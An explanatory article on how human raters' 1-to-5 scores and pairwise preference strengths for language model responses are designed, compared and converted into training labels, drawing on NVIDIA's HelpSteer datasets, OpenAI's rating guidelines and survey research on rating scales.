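# How human raters' 1-to-5 quality scores rank pairs of language model responses

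## What are raters asked to do with two responses?

Companies that build AI assistants pay people called raters (many papers say annotators or labellers) to judge how good the assistants' answers are. Developers use these judgments to train later models. The assistants run on language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt (the question or instruction a user types).

Raters mostly give two kinds of judgment. An overall-quality score is a single number, often from 1 to 5, for a whole response. A pairwise preference is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and many developers also ask for the preference strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better". If a rater scores one response 4 and the other 2, the score gap is 2, and one would expect the rater to prefer the response that scored 4. Developers train on both kinds of label, so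 it matters to them how well that expectation holds and how much the size of the gap means.

### One task from start to finish

NVIDIA ran one of the better documented rating tasks. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the data along with the main rules and several worked examples from the raters' guidelines.

The rater starts with a prompt and two responses. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a list of four things that can increase the emission of oxygen, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, labelled d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters, and two of its four items are respiration and exercise, which use up oxygen.

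The rater then scores each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a five-point scale that the dataset stores as 0 to 4. Helpfulness is the closest of the five to an overall quality score. For example, a rater might give Response 1 a 4 for helpfulness and Response 2 a 1. These scores are invented, because the worked example includes only the comparison that follows.

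The rater then picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with three strengths of preference on each side and no option to call the responses equal. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", covers pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The example for it is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8pm and the other 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

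Raters are asked to compare the two responses using a fixed order of priorities: instruction following, correctness, formatting, then clarity. Good formatting should therefore not make up for a wrong answer. Instructions include implied ones, so a request for a five-day trip to Portugal with a focus on surfing calls for a five-day itinerary in Portugal with plenty of surfing. Raters should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact. If the question rests on a false premise, they should favour the response that challenges it.

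In the oxygen example, the rater judged Response 1 "much better" and gave a short written reason, citing the capital letters and the errors about respiration. Raters type their reasons into a free-text box, with little guidance on how to write them. The reasons average about four sentences, and about 98% discuss both responses. Some raters wrote that the two responses were equal, an answer the form did not offer.

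Scale AI supplied the raters and gave each task to three to five of them, who worked independently. Each rater scores both responses just before comparing them, so the comparison is not a fully separate check on the scores. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 1 is very unlikely to prefer the one scored 1.

### Why developers want these labels

The labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer good, so developers collect people's preferences instead, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF. He adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

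RLHF has three steps. First, developers collect judgments from raters, as in the task above. Second, they use the judgments to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for responses raters would probably like. Third, they have the assistant answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

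In the most successful version of that last step that Wang and colleagues tried, the assistant writes four responses to each prompt, and the procedure compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. Suppose the rewards are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The response with 2.0 is 1.33 above the average of the others, about 0.67, so training makes it more likely. The response with 1.0 matches the average of the others, so the comparison makes it neither more nor less likely. The two responses with 0.5 are each about 0.67 below the average of the others, so training makes them less likely. A further term penalises the assistant for drifting far from the model it started as.

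A reward model spares developers from asking a person to judge every response an assistant generates during training. The final NVIDIA dataset holds 7,118 pairs with usable preferences, which is small compared with the volume of text generated in training. Scoring a response with the reward model takes about as much computing as generating one more token (a word or piece of a word).

The method for training language model assistants dates to two 2022 projects, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had already collected human preferences between summaries in 2020. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the assistant on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but they still need someone to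 choose the preferred response.

A preference label only compares one response with another. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, and that a model can still learn from a pair of wrong answers if one is less wrong than the other. NVIDIA's team, however, discarded every "Neither response is valid" label. Lambert also reports that developers want both responses to come from the model they are training or a closely related one. Models differ in their writing habits, and preferences about one model's habits are less useful for correcting another's.

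### Scoring one response and comparing two

When a rater scores a single response, a developer can check the score against a threshold, for instance by keeping only responses that scored 3 or more. This doesn't work with the number a rater gives when comparing two responses, because that number describes how the two relate and has no meaning for either one on its own.

Ratings and comparison scores can look identical in a data file, but the same number means different things. On an ordinary rating form, 1 is the lowest mark. On the five-point comparison form that Lambert gives as an example, 1 means response A is clearly better, 3 means a tie, and 5 means response B is clearly better.

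Both forms use an ordinal scale, whose points have an order but not necessarily equal distances between them. A rater who gives one response a 4 and another a 3 considers the first better, but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 1 to 2. Subtracting one score from another treats the steps as equal, and so does the common practice of averaging several raters' scores.

A question of this form is usually called a Likert-type item, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who used such questions in the 1930s to measure attitudes. It is a single question with ordered answers, classically running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is the total over several such items, but writers on language models use "Likert" more loosely. Wang and colleagues call a single five-point score "Likert-5", and Lambert applies the name to comparison forms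 as well.

Developers have combined scores and comparisons in different ways. In the table, the scale for Anthropic's data comes from Lambert, and the other designs come from Wang and colleagues.

| Design | Date | Responses per prompt | Scale | Preference strength recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 2022 | 2 | Eight-point comparison, no tie | Yes, but reward model training used only the direction |
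| Meta's Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 | Forced choice | Yes |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer | 2024 | 4 | Five-point scores for five qualities | No, raters made no comparison |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 2 | Five-point scores for five qualities, then a forced choice | Yes, at three levels |

A scale with an even number of points, like the one on Anthropic's form, has no midpoint, so raters must choose one response over the other. On Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, they can also choose a tie.

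Anthropic's raters conversed with the model themselves and chose between two candidate answers, whereas NVIDIA's raters received ready-made prompts. Lambert lists as an open question, credited to the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The concern is that raters who wrote the prompt may reward sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with them.

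NVIDIA features so heavily in the public record because other developers release little. It added another dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, in 2025, and Lambert counts that dataset and its predecessor among the largest recent public collections of human preferences. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Cost is one obstacle. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as relatively small, and he expects the buyer to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones as the two sides work out what the instructions mean.

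### Project Lily

Drawing on a leak, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (404 Media, 14 September) that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Google's Gemini displays a similar notice about some saved chats.

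The French technology site Clubic describes the procedure from Cox's report. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the prompt, which a filter has tried to strip of personal details. The prompt sometimes comes with a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. The contractor writes one sentence on what the user is trying to get, compares four responses, and notes at least three points that fit or fail to fit the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor then scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the judgment in writing. Medical, legal and financial answers that give no sources need extra care.

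Apart from the opening summary, OpenAI's task is close to NVIDIA's, with more responses and a finer scale. Four responses make six pairs, so a contractor who gives four different scores orders six pairs in one task, compared with one pair in a two-response task. Equal scores leave some pairs without a winner, which a forced choice is meant to prevent. If OpenAI derives its preferences from the scores alone, the score gap is the only record of how much better one response is than another.

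The contractors and NVIDIA's raters judge responses by different standards. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors steer ChatGPT towards less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, while NVIDIA's guidelines rank correctness second only to instruction following. A fluent, modest answer with a subtle error could therefore score well under OpenAI's rules but badly under NVIDIA's. One contractor complained that Project Lily's guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, so scores of 5 from different months may not reflect the same standard.

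## What does a score from 1 to 5 stand for?

Raters can use a scale in the same way only if they share a description of what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Survey researchers call the written description of a score an anchor. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the anchors that NVIDIA's raters used for helpfulness, which the guidelines also call the "overall quality rating".

The table shortens these anchors. Adding one to each of NVIDIA's stored scores puts them on a 1-to-5 scale without changing the gap between any two scores. The last column comes from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a later dataset whose raters had to begin their written feedback with one of five words for how helpful the response was.

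| Score, 1 to 5 | Stored as | Anchor for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 | Word in HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Extremely helpful, and completely in the spirit of the request | perfectly |
| 4 | 3 | Mostly helpful and mainly what the user wanted, with some room for improvement | mostly |
| 3 | 2 | Partially helpful, but misses the user's overall goal in some way | partially |
| 2 | 1 | Borderline unhelpful: mostly misses what the user wanted, but still usable in a small way | slightly |
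| 1 | 0 | Not useful at all: misses the essence of what the user wanted | not |

All five scores are defined by how well the response does what the user wanted, with no reference to length or style. A 3 means the response missed the user's goal in some way, so the middle of the scale isn't neutral. The steps between scores also look uneven, which an ordinal scale allows. A response that scores 4 rather than 5 needs some polishing, while one that scores 3 rather than 4 doesn't do what the user wanted.

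The anchors don't mention the other response either, but the comparison can still affect the score. For the original HelpSteer dataset, raters scored each response independently. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had them score two responses to the same prompt one after the other, because early checks suggested that this gave better calibrated scores. NVIDIA reasoned that a response much better than the other should get a much higher helpfulness score. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by contrast, raters must justify each helpfulness score in 2 to 10 sentences without referring to the other response.

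OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses a different kind of scale for judging summaries. Its overall-quality scale runs from 1 to 7 but defines only three points. A 1 is a terrible summary, a 4 is an okay one that "could be significantly improved", and a 7 is excellent. Raters had to work out the other four points for themselves. They were also told to give a high score to a summary that is hard to improve and a low score to one that could be better in many ways. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors apply much the same test for their top score.

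*Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a language model that scores responses even shorter anchors for the five points: "very poor", "poor", "neutral", "good" and "excellent". A 3 is therefore a neutral mark, unlike on NVIDIA's scale, where it means the response has a shortcoming.

When the anchors are short, raters rely more on examples and training to learn what each score means. The OpenAI team gave its raters several summaries that the researchers had already scored, with explanations. NVIDIA's raters for the original HelpSteer took a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses.

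### Turning several merits into one number

A response can be accurate but badly organised, or follow every instruction but get a fact wrong. The rater still has to give it one score, and NVIDIA's anchors include no formula for doing so.

NVIDIA's raters follow an order of priorities when they compare responses: instruction following, correctness, formatting, then clarity. This order is the closest thing to a rule for what the scores mean. Applying it to scores is an extrapolation, although the same raters gave both kinds of judgment. Wang and colleagues also specify what each priority covers. The core instruction counts for more than side requirements. A table falls under instruction following if the user asked for it, and under formatting if it merely suits the answer. Incomplete answers are less correct than complete ones, and needless length counts against clarity.

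Other guidelines rank the merits differently. For comparing summaries, OpenAI listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, and generally gave more weight to the items near the top. This puts clarity before accuracy, the reverse of NVIDIA's order. OpenAI told raters that there were no fixed rules for trading one item against another and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for rating projects, puts helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness, and asks raters to explain any trade-off in writing.

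Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell and why. Response A is three well-written paragraphs on the protests and the confused press conference, but it dates the fall to 1991. Response B is two plain sentences: "It fell on 9 November 1989. Mass protests had weakened the East German government, and a spokesman wrongly announced that people could cross the border immediately."

Both responses address both halves of the question, so they are about equal on instruction following. B is more correct, and under NVIDIA's order A cannot make up for that with better writing. On the helpfulness anchors, A fits a 3 because it fails on half of what the user wanted to know, and B fits a 4 because it does what the user asked but explains little. That puts B ahead by 1 point, though another rater could reasonably give A a 2 or B a 5.

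How much A's score drops depends on how central the mistake is. If A had given the right date and misspelt the spokesman's name, a 4 would be easy to defend and the two responses might tie. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) includes a stricter rule for an automated judge that scores up to 100. A materially wrong central claim should normally keep a correctness score below 40, however long, confident or well presented the response is. That limit is below the middle of the scale, whereas a 3 out of 5 is at the middle.

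A rater who doesn't notice the wrong date might give A a 5 and B a 4, which reverses the preference. The HelpSteer2 form offers some protection that a single overall score doesn't, because raters also tick a box if a response contains incorrect information and state whether they are very confident, somewhat confident or unsure about its correctness.

### One overall score or several separate ones

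A developer who sees only a 3 for Response A cannot tell whether it lost marks for the date or for the writing. Separate scores, perhaps a 3 for correctness and a 5 for coherence, would show that the date was the problem.

NVIDIA began collecting separate scores for this purpose. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *HELPSTEER* that models trained on unexplained preferences can pick up accidental patterns, such as favouring long responses whether or not they help. One of their examples asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that merely copies the start of the passage is clear but useless, and it gets 4 out of 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness.

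Only some of the separate scores measure quality. Coherence and correctness run from bad to good, but complexity runs from basic to expert language and verbosity from succinct to wordy. A high score for complexity or verbosity is not necessarily better than a low one, so adding up all the scores would make no sense.

An overall score can also reflect something that the separate scores miss. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" and a full sentence with the same content both get 4 out of 4 for correctness and coherence. But the full sentence, which isn't quite what the user asked for, gets 3 for helpfulness, while "No" gets 4.

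Despite its label, the "overall quality rating" leaves out safety. In another HelpSteer2 example, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one response says that eczema may be a sign of a tainted body and soul. That response scored 0 for correctness but 1 for helpfulness, one point more than the harmless sentence about blue light. Raters recorded the harm in a separate pass-or-fail judgment of safety, which the response failed.

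The next table shows average scores on the 0-to-4 scale and each separate score's Pearson correlation with helpfulness. The correlation is 1 when two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Score | Mean, HelpSteer (2023) | Mean, HelpSteer2 (2024) | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
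| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness is the strongest predictor of helpfulness in both datasets. In HelpSteer, the four separate scores together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness). The other three scores therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once the correctness score is known.

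This doesn't show that raters care about little besides facts. NVIDIA's definition of correctness includes completeness and whether the response carried out the task, so it overlaps with helpfulness. The same rater also gives both scores within minutes, so a good impression that raises one score can also raise the other.

The correlation may also have risen from 0.85 to 0.94 for more than one reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. But HelpSteer2 combined the scores of several raters, which removes some random error, while HelpSteer used only one rater's score. HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores were also more spread out. Either change would raise the correlation even if raters judged exactly as before.

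NVIDIA had a language model classify the reasons that raters wrote for their preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. The model classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Correctness leads again, but by much less than you would expect from the correlations.

Raters who give separate scores must make five judgments where one might be enough, and the developer still has to decide how much each score should count. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than one trained on all five scores. NVIDIA nevertheless kept all five in its guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

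### How many points a scale needs

A scale with few points produces many ties. If raters used every point equally often and scored two responses independently, the responses would tie one time in five on a five-point scale and one time in ten on a ten-point scale. Adding points helps only if raters can tell them apart, and few people could explain the difference between a 71 and a 72 on a 100-point scale.

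Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, tested this on 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester. Each person rated five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they knew, on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. The table gives the correlation between the two rounds and what people thought of each scale.

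| Points on the scale | Correlation between rounds | Ease of use (0 to 100) | Allows adequate expression of feelings (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Scales with two, three or four points did worst on nearly every measure. Preston and Colman recommended 7, 9 or 10 points and thought the popularity of five-point scales "less justified". Their tests only weakly support that view of five-point scales. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from any longer scale in reliability, validity or how well it separated satisfied from dissatisfied customers. People felt clearly less able to express themselves with it than with the seven-point scale, but it was the easiest to use.

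Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, similarly suggested between four and seven points and found little gain beyond seven. However, *Response Options*, an online overview, also includes studies that found no difference between short and long scales.

Preston and Colman warned against generalising beyond the people and scales they studied. Their raters judged restaurants from memory, which is quite unlike checking two long answers for errors, and their scales had labels only at the two ends, unlike NVIDIA's. Still, raters of language model responses seem to notice differences smaller than one point on a five-point scale. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal.

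Adding points without adding anchors may not solve the problem. When *Judging the Judges* expands its scale from five points to ten, each label covers two numbers. Both 7 and 8 mean "good", and the judge has no instructions for choosing between them.

Scales of different lengths also make score gaps hard to compare. Preston and Colman put most of their scales on a common footing with this formula:

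rescaled score = (rating − 1) ÷ (number of points − 1) × 100

The formula converts a 4 on a five-point scale to 75 and a 4 on a seven-point scale to 50. A one-point gap becomes 25 points on the first scale and about 17 on the second. The descriptions attached to the scores may still differ after conversion. The midpoints of NVIDIA's helpfulness scale and OpenAI's summary scale both become 50, but NVIDIA's midpoint describes a response that misses the user's goal in some way, while OpenAI's describes an okay summary.

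### When most responses are good

A scale has a ceiling effect when so many responses earn the top score that the scale no longer separates them. A rater may see that one excellent response is better than another but still have to give both a 5.

Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4, which is 0.36 below the maximum. Any score below the maximum is at least one point short, so at most 36% of scores can be below it and at least 64% must be perfect. If the two responses in a pair were scored independently, both would get a perfect coherence score, and so tie, in at least 41% of pairs.

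The ceiling also helps explain why the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. A score that barely varies cannot track anything closely, a limitation that Preston and Colman also describe for short scales. Raters may care about coherence as much as ever and would presumably still mark down a muddled response, but they rarely see one.

Helpfulness scores were further below the maximum, with a mean of 2.87 out of 4 and a much wider spread. But most of the responses came from models built in 2024 or earlier, and better models would score higher if the prompts and anchors stayed the same.

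One remedy is to make the top score harder to earn. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* requires its automated judge to find positive evidence that a response is close to ideal, not just an absence of obvious errors, before giving it a score near 100. Demanding wording alone is probably not enough, since NVIDIA's top anchor for coherence already requires the response to be "perfectly clear" and raters still gave most responses the top score. Developers can also choose harder prompts, on which responses are more likely to differ. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA sorted prompts into five levels of complexity and gave the highest level twice the weight of the others.

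## How does the gap between two scores become a preference with a strength?

A developer can turn the scores for two responses into a preference by subtracting one from the other. The sign of the gap shows which response is preferred, and its size shows how strongly. Alternatively, the developer can ask raters to compare the two responses after scoring them and choose the strength themselves. Subtraction needs no extra work from raters, but the result can be no more fine-grained than the scores. Asking raters to compare takes longer, and their preference may differ from what the scores imply.

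### Computing the preference from the scores

The developer needs a table to convert the size of the gap into words. The table below is an illustration, not a published rule. It uses NVIDIA's three strength labels, so the two largest gaps share a label.

| Size of gap | Pairs of scores that produce it | Illustrative label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–5, 4–4, 3–3, 2–2, 1–1 | No preference |
| 1 | 5–4, 4–3, 3–2, 2–1 | Slightly better |
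| 2 | 5–3, 4–2, 3–1 | Better |
| 3 | 5–2, 4–1 | Much better |
| 4 | 5–1 | Much better |

Each label covers different situations. A 5–4 pair and a 4–3 pair both get "slightly better", although under NVIDIA's helpfulness anchors only the second includes a response that misses the user's goal. The table also gives two perfect responses the same label as two useless ones.

Preferences computed from scores are consistent with one another. If response A outscores response B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. By contrast, a rater who compares the responses two at a time could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

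Some developers record only which response scored higher, not by how much. Lambert gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose users pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. GPT-4, rather than people, scored each of four responses on four qualities, and one conversion to preferences averaged those four scores. Suppose the averages are 8.5, 8.25, 6 and 3. The 8.5 response could be paired with the 8.25 or the 3, and either way the label would record only that the 8.5 response was chosen and the other rejected.

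### Asking raters for the strength

In HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's raters chose the strength of each preference themselves. The dataset stores their choices as whole numbers from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), excluding 0. The table condenses Wang and colleagues' published definitions.

| Choice | When raters should use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste. The responses do not differ in instruction following or correctness, only a little in clarity or formatting. |
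| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate. Or the better one breaks some instructions or misleads, while the other is wrong or ignores the instructions altogether. |
| Much better | One response is correct and the other is not, or one follows all the instructions and the other does not, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting. |
| Neither response is valid | Neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. |

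If a rater considers two responses tied in every other respect, the shorter one should win. If they are also the same length, the rater decides.

These definitions depend mainly on what kind of fault separates the responses, so they can lead to a very different label than the score gap does. In the Berlin Wall example, A is well written but gives the wrong year, and B is plain but correct. With scores of 3 and 4, the gap is 1, so B is "slightly better" in the illustrative table. Under NVIDIA's definitions, that label can't apply when the responses differ in correctness, and "much better" seems to fit because only B is correct. A gets credit under the helpfulness anchors for the half it got right, but the strength definitions treat correctness as almost all or nothing.

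In NVIDIA's oxygen example, where the list had to start from a lower-case d, the scores and the definitions would probably give the same label. Under NVIDIA's priorities, a rater first checks instruction following. Response 2's capital letters break an instruction that Response 1 follows, which already rules out "slightly better". The rater then checks correctness. Response 2 is wrong about respiration and exercise, while Response 1 has no such errors, so Response 1 is "much better" and the rater doesn't need to consider formatting or clarity. The invented scores of 4 and 1 give a gap of 3, which also means "much better".

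Small changes to Response 2 would change the answer. If it had listed four sound actions but kept the capital letters, it would be a usable list that breaks one instruction. "Better" then seems the closest fit, though a strict rater could defend "much better". If it had also used lower-case letters, "slightly better" would be possible, and Response 1 would win a tie because it is shorter.

The boundary between "slightly better" and "better" is less clear, even in NVIDIA's own examples. One prompt asks for the benefits of renewable energy. Both responses are short paragraphs, and the rater mentions no errors in either. The rater judged Response 1 "better" because it adds a point about the transition to renewables, but wrote hesitantly that one "could consider" it the better response. That sounds like a matter of taste, which NVIDIA puts under "slightly better". A rater who saw the two as tied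 would have had to prefer Response 2 because it is shorter, at 43 words to 50, so reasonable raters could disagree about the direction as well as the strength.

Raters can't choose "Neither response is valid" just because both responses could be improved. If neither has a critical error, they must still pick a response. NVIDIA removed only the individual "neither" labels from HelpSteer2-Preference, but it removed the whole pair from HelpSteer3-Preference if even one rater had chosen that option.

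A developer who collects both scores and strengths could require them to match. Under a strict rule, a rater who gave scores of 4 and 3 would have to choose "slightly better", so the separate question would add no information. The rule would also fail when the scores are equal, because a forced choice has no option for a tie. A looser rule could stop raters from preferring the response they scored lower. That would catch slips, such as clicking on the wrong side of the form, but it would also hide genuine conflicts between a rater's scores and comparisons. NVIDIA's published strength definitions don't mention the scores.

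### How closely gaps and strengths matched

NVIDIA's raters generally chose stronger preferences when the score gaps were larger. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9024 between the overall preference for a pair and the gap in its helpfulness scores. A straight line based on the gap would therefore account for about 81% of the variation in preferences. The figure would probably be lower for individual raters, because the scores and the preferences both combine several people's judgments, which cancels some random error.

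Wang and colleagues also write that slight preferences are "most commonly (58.0%)" associated with a one-point gap, and strong preferences "frequently (93.4%)" with a gap of 3 or 4. The first figure most naturally means that 58.0% of slight preferences came from pairs one point apart, but it could also mean that 58.0% of pairs one point apart led to a slight preference. On the first reading, the figures don't give the probability that a pair with a given gap will get a given label.

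Their other percentages are easier to interpret. Together they give this breakdown of all pairs, including those NVIDIA later left out of training because they had no overall preference.

| | Overall preference | No overall preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different helpfulness scores | 65.8% | 7.4% | 73.2% |
| Equal helpfulness scores | 12.2% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| Total | 78.0% | 22.0% | 100% |

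In about one pair in five, either the scores differed but the raters had no overall preference, or the scores were equal but the raters preferred one response. Wang and colleagues attribute most cases of the first kind to raters who disagreed and whose choices cancelled out.

Raters still preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, which suggests that they notice differences smaller than one point. But some of these preferences may come from the rule that raters should pick the shorter response when they see no difference in quality. Raters who follow this rule can agree on a winner without having noticed anything better about it.

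### Equal gaps and unequal differences

Subtracting scores also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. In a common statistical model of ordinal scales, each response has an underlying quality that can take any value, and cut-offs that need not be evenly spaced divide the range of quality into scores.

Suppose the cut-offs are 0, 1, 1.5 and 3. Then a score of 1 means the response's quality is below 0, a 2 means it is from 0 to 1, a 3 from 1 to 1.5, a 4 from 1.5 to 3, and a 5 above 3.

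| Qualities | Difference in quality | Scores | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.6 | 0.2 | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 1.6 and 2.9 | 1.3 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 1.4 and 2.9 | 1.5 | 3 and 4 | 1 |

A preference computed from the two scores would reflect a difference of 0.2 but not one of 1.3, and it would have the same strength for differences of 0.2 and 1.5.

Some of this is ordinary rounding, which would happen even with evenly spaced cut-offs. Uneven spacing adds a systematic error. In this example, the midpoint of the range for a 3 is 0.75 above the midpoint for a 2 and 1 below the midpoint for a 4, so a one-point gap tends to reflect a larger difference in quality between a 3 and a 4 than between a 2 and a 3.

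Real raters don't apply cut-offs exactly. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out a standard version of the model that allows for chance:

P(score ≤ k) = σ(cₖ − q)

Here q is the response's quality, cₖ is the cut-off between scores k and k + 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With the cut-offs above, a response of quality 1.6 scores 3 or less with probability σ(1.5 − 1.6) ≈ 0.475, and 4 or less with probability σ(3 − 1.6) ≈ 0.802. The probability that it scores exactly 4 is the difference, about 0.33.

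The objection is less serious when many raters score each response, because their scores vary by chance. Under this formula, responses of quality 1.4, 1.6 and 2.9 would average about 3.04, 3.20 and 4.09. The gaps between neighbouring averages are 0.16 and 0.89, so the larger difference in quality now produces the larger gap. But a developer with one rater, or even NVIDIA's three to five, can't count on getting close to those averages.

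Asking raters how strongly they prefer one response avoids subtracting scores, but strength labels are ordinal too. The step from "slightly better" to "better" may not equal the step from "better" to "much better", although coding the labels as 1, 2 and 3 treats the steps as equal. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the cut-offs between strengths from the data while training a reward model. NVIDIA's labels have three strengths on each side of a tie, so separating them requires six cut-offs.

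Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the two sides of the form mirror each other, so that "Response 1 is much better" stands for as large a difference as "Response 2 is much better". Reward models with mirrored cut-offs had the higher average score in 10 of 12 comparisons with models that learned the cut-offs for each side separately. They conclude that raters use the two sides alike. The mirrored version also has half as many cut-offs to estimate, which could explain some of its advantage.

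Different groups of raters may also use the labels differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI judged general, science and coding prompts, and their overall preferences clustered around "better" for one response or the other. Raters from a second company, Translated, judged prompts in languages other than English, and their preferences clustered around zero. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations.

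Neither explanation is enough by itself. The preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference came from Scale AI's raters and also clustered around zero. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT, but the preferences on them still clustered around "better". Whatever the cause, a developer who pools such data can't assume that "better" always marks the same difference in quality.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each label a numerical meaning. Guidelines would tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This gives the strengths a common unit, but it changes the question from how much better a response is to how many people would prefer it. If two answers are identical except that one ends with a needless sentence, nearly everyone might prefer the shorter one, even though it is only slightly better.

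### Ties and forced choice

NVIDIA made raters choose between the two responses, with no tie option, so that they would look harder for small differences. Wang and colleagues cite survey research from 2000 by McCarty and Shrum, which found that forced rankings separated people's preferences more clearly than ratings did. That finding supports asking for comparisons as well as scores, but it doesn't show that comparisons work better without a tie option.

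Forcing raters to choose also doesn't prevent ties in the final data. If two raters consider Response 1 slightly better and a third considers Response 2 slightly better, their average is −1/3, which rounds to 0. About 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference ended up at 0, and NVIDIA excluded them from training. Meta discarded even more of its close calls for Llama 3. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's raters used four strengths, but Meta trained only on pairs with the top two, which it treated as the same. Many of the pairs that take raters the most effort to decide are therefore never used in training.

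When a rater sees little difference between two responses, something other than quality may determine which one they prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Raters slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of those points. Some raters may favour whichever response they read last when they can't otherwise choose. But Response 2 may have come from a stronger model more often, and it also tended to get higher helpfulness scores.

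Liu and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that allowing ties makes each label a less noisy guide to what people in general prefer. Suppose a vote for Response 1 counts as 1, a vote for Response 2 as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If 80% of people would prefer Response 1, then in a forced choice 80% of raters give a 1 and 20% give a 0. If a tie is available, 60% might give a 1 and 40% a 0.5. Both sets of labels average 0.8, but the variance is 0.16 in the forced choice and 0.06 with ties.

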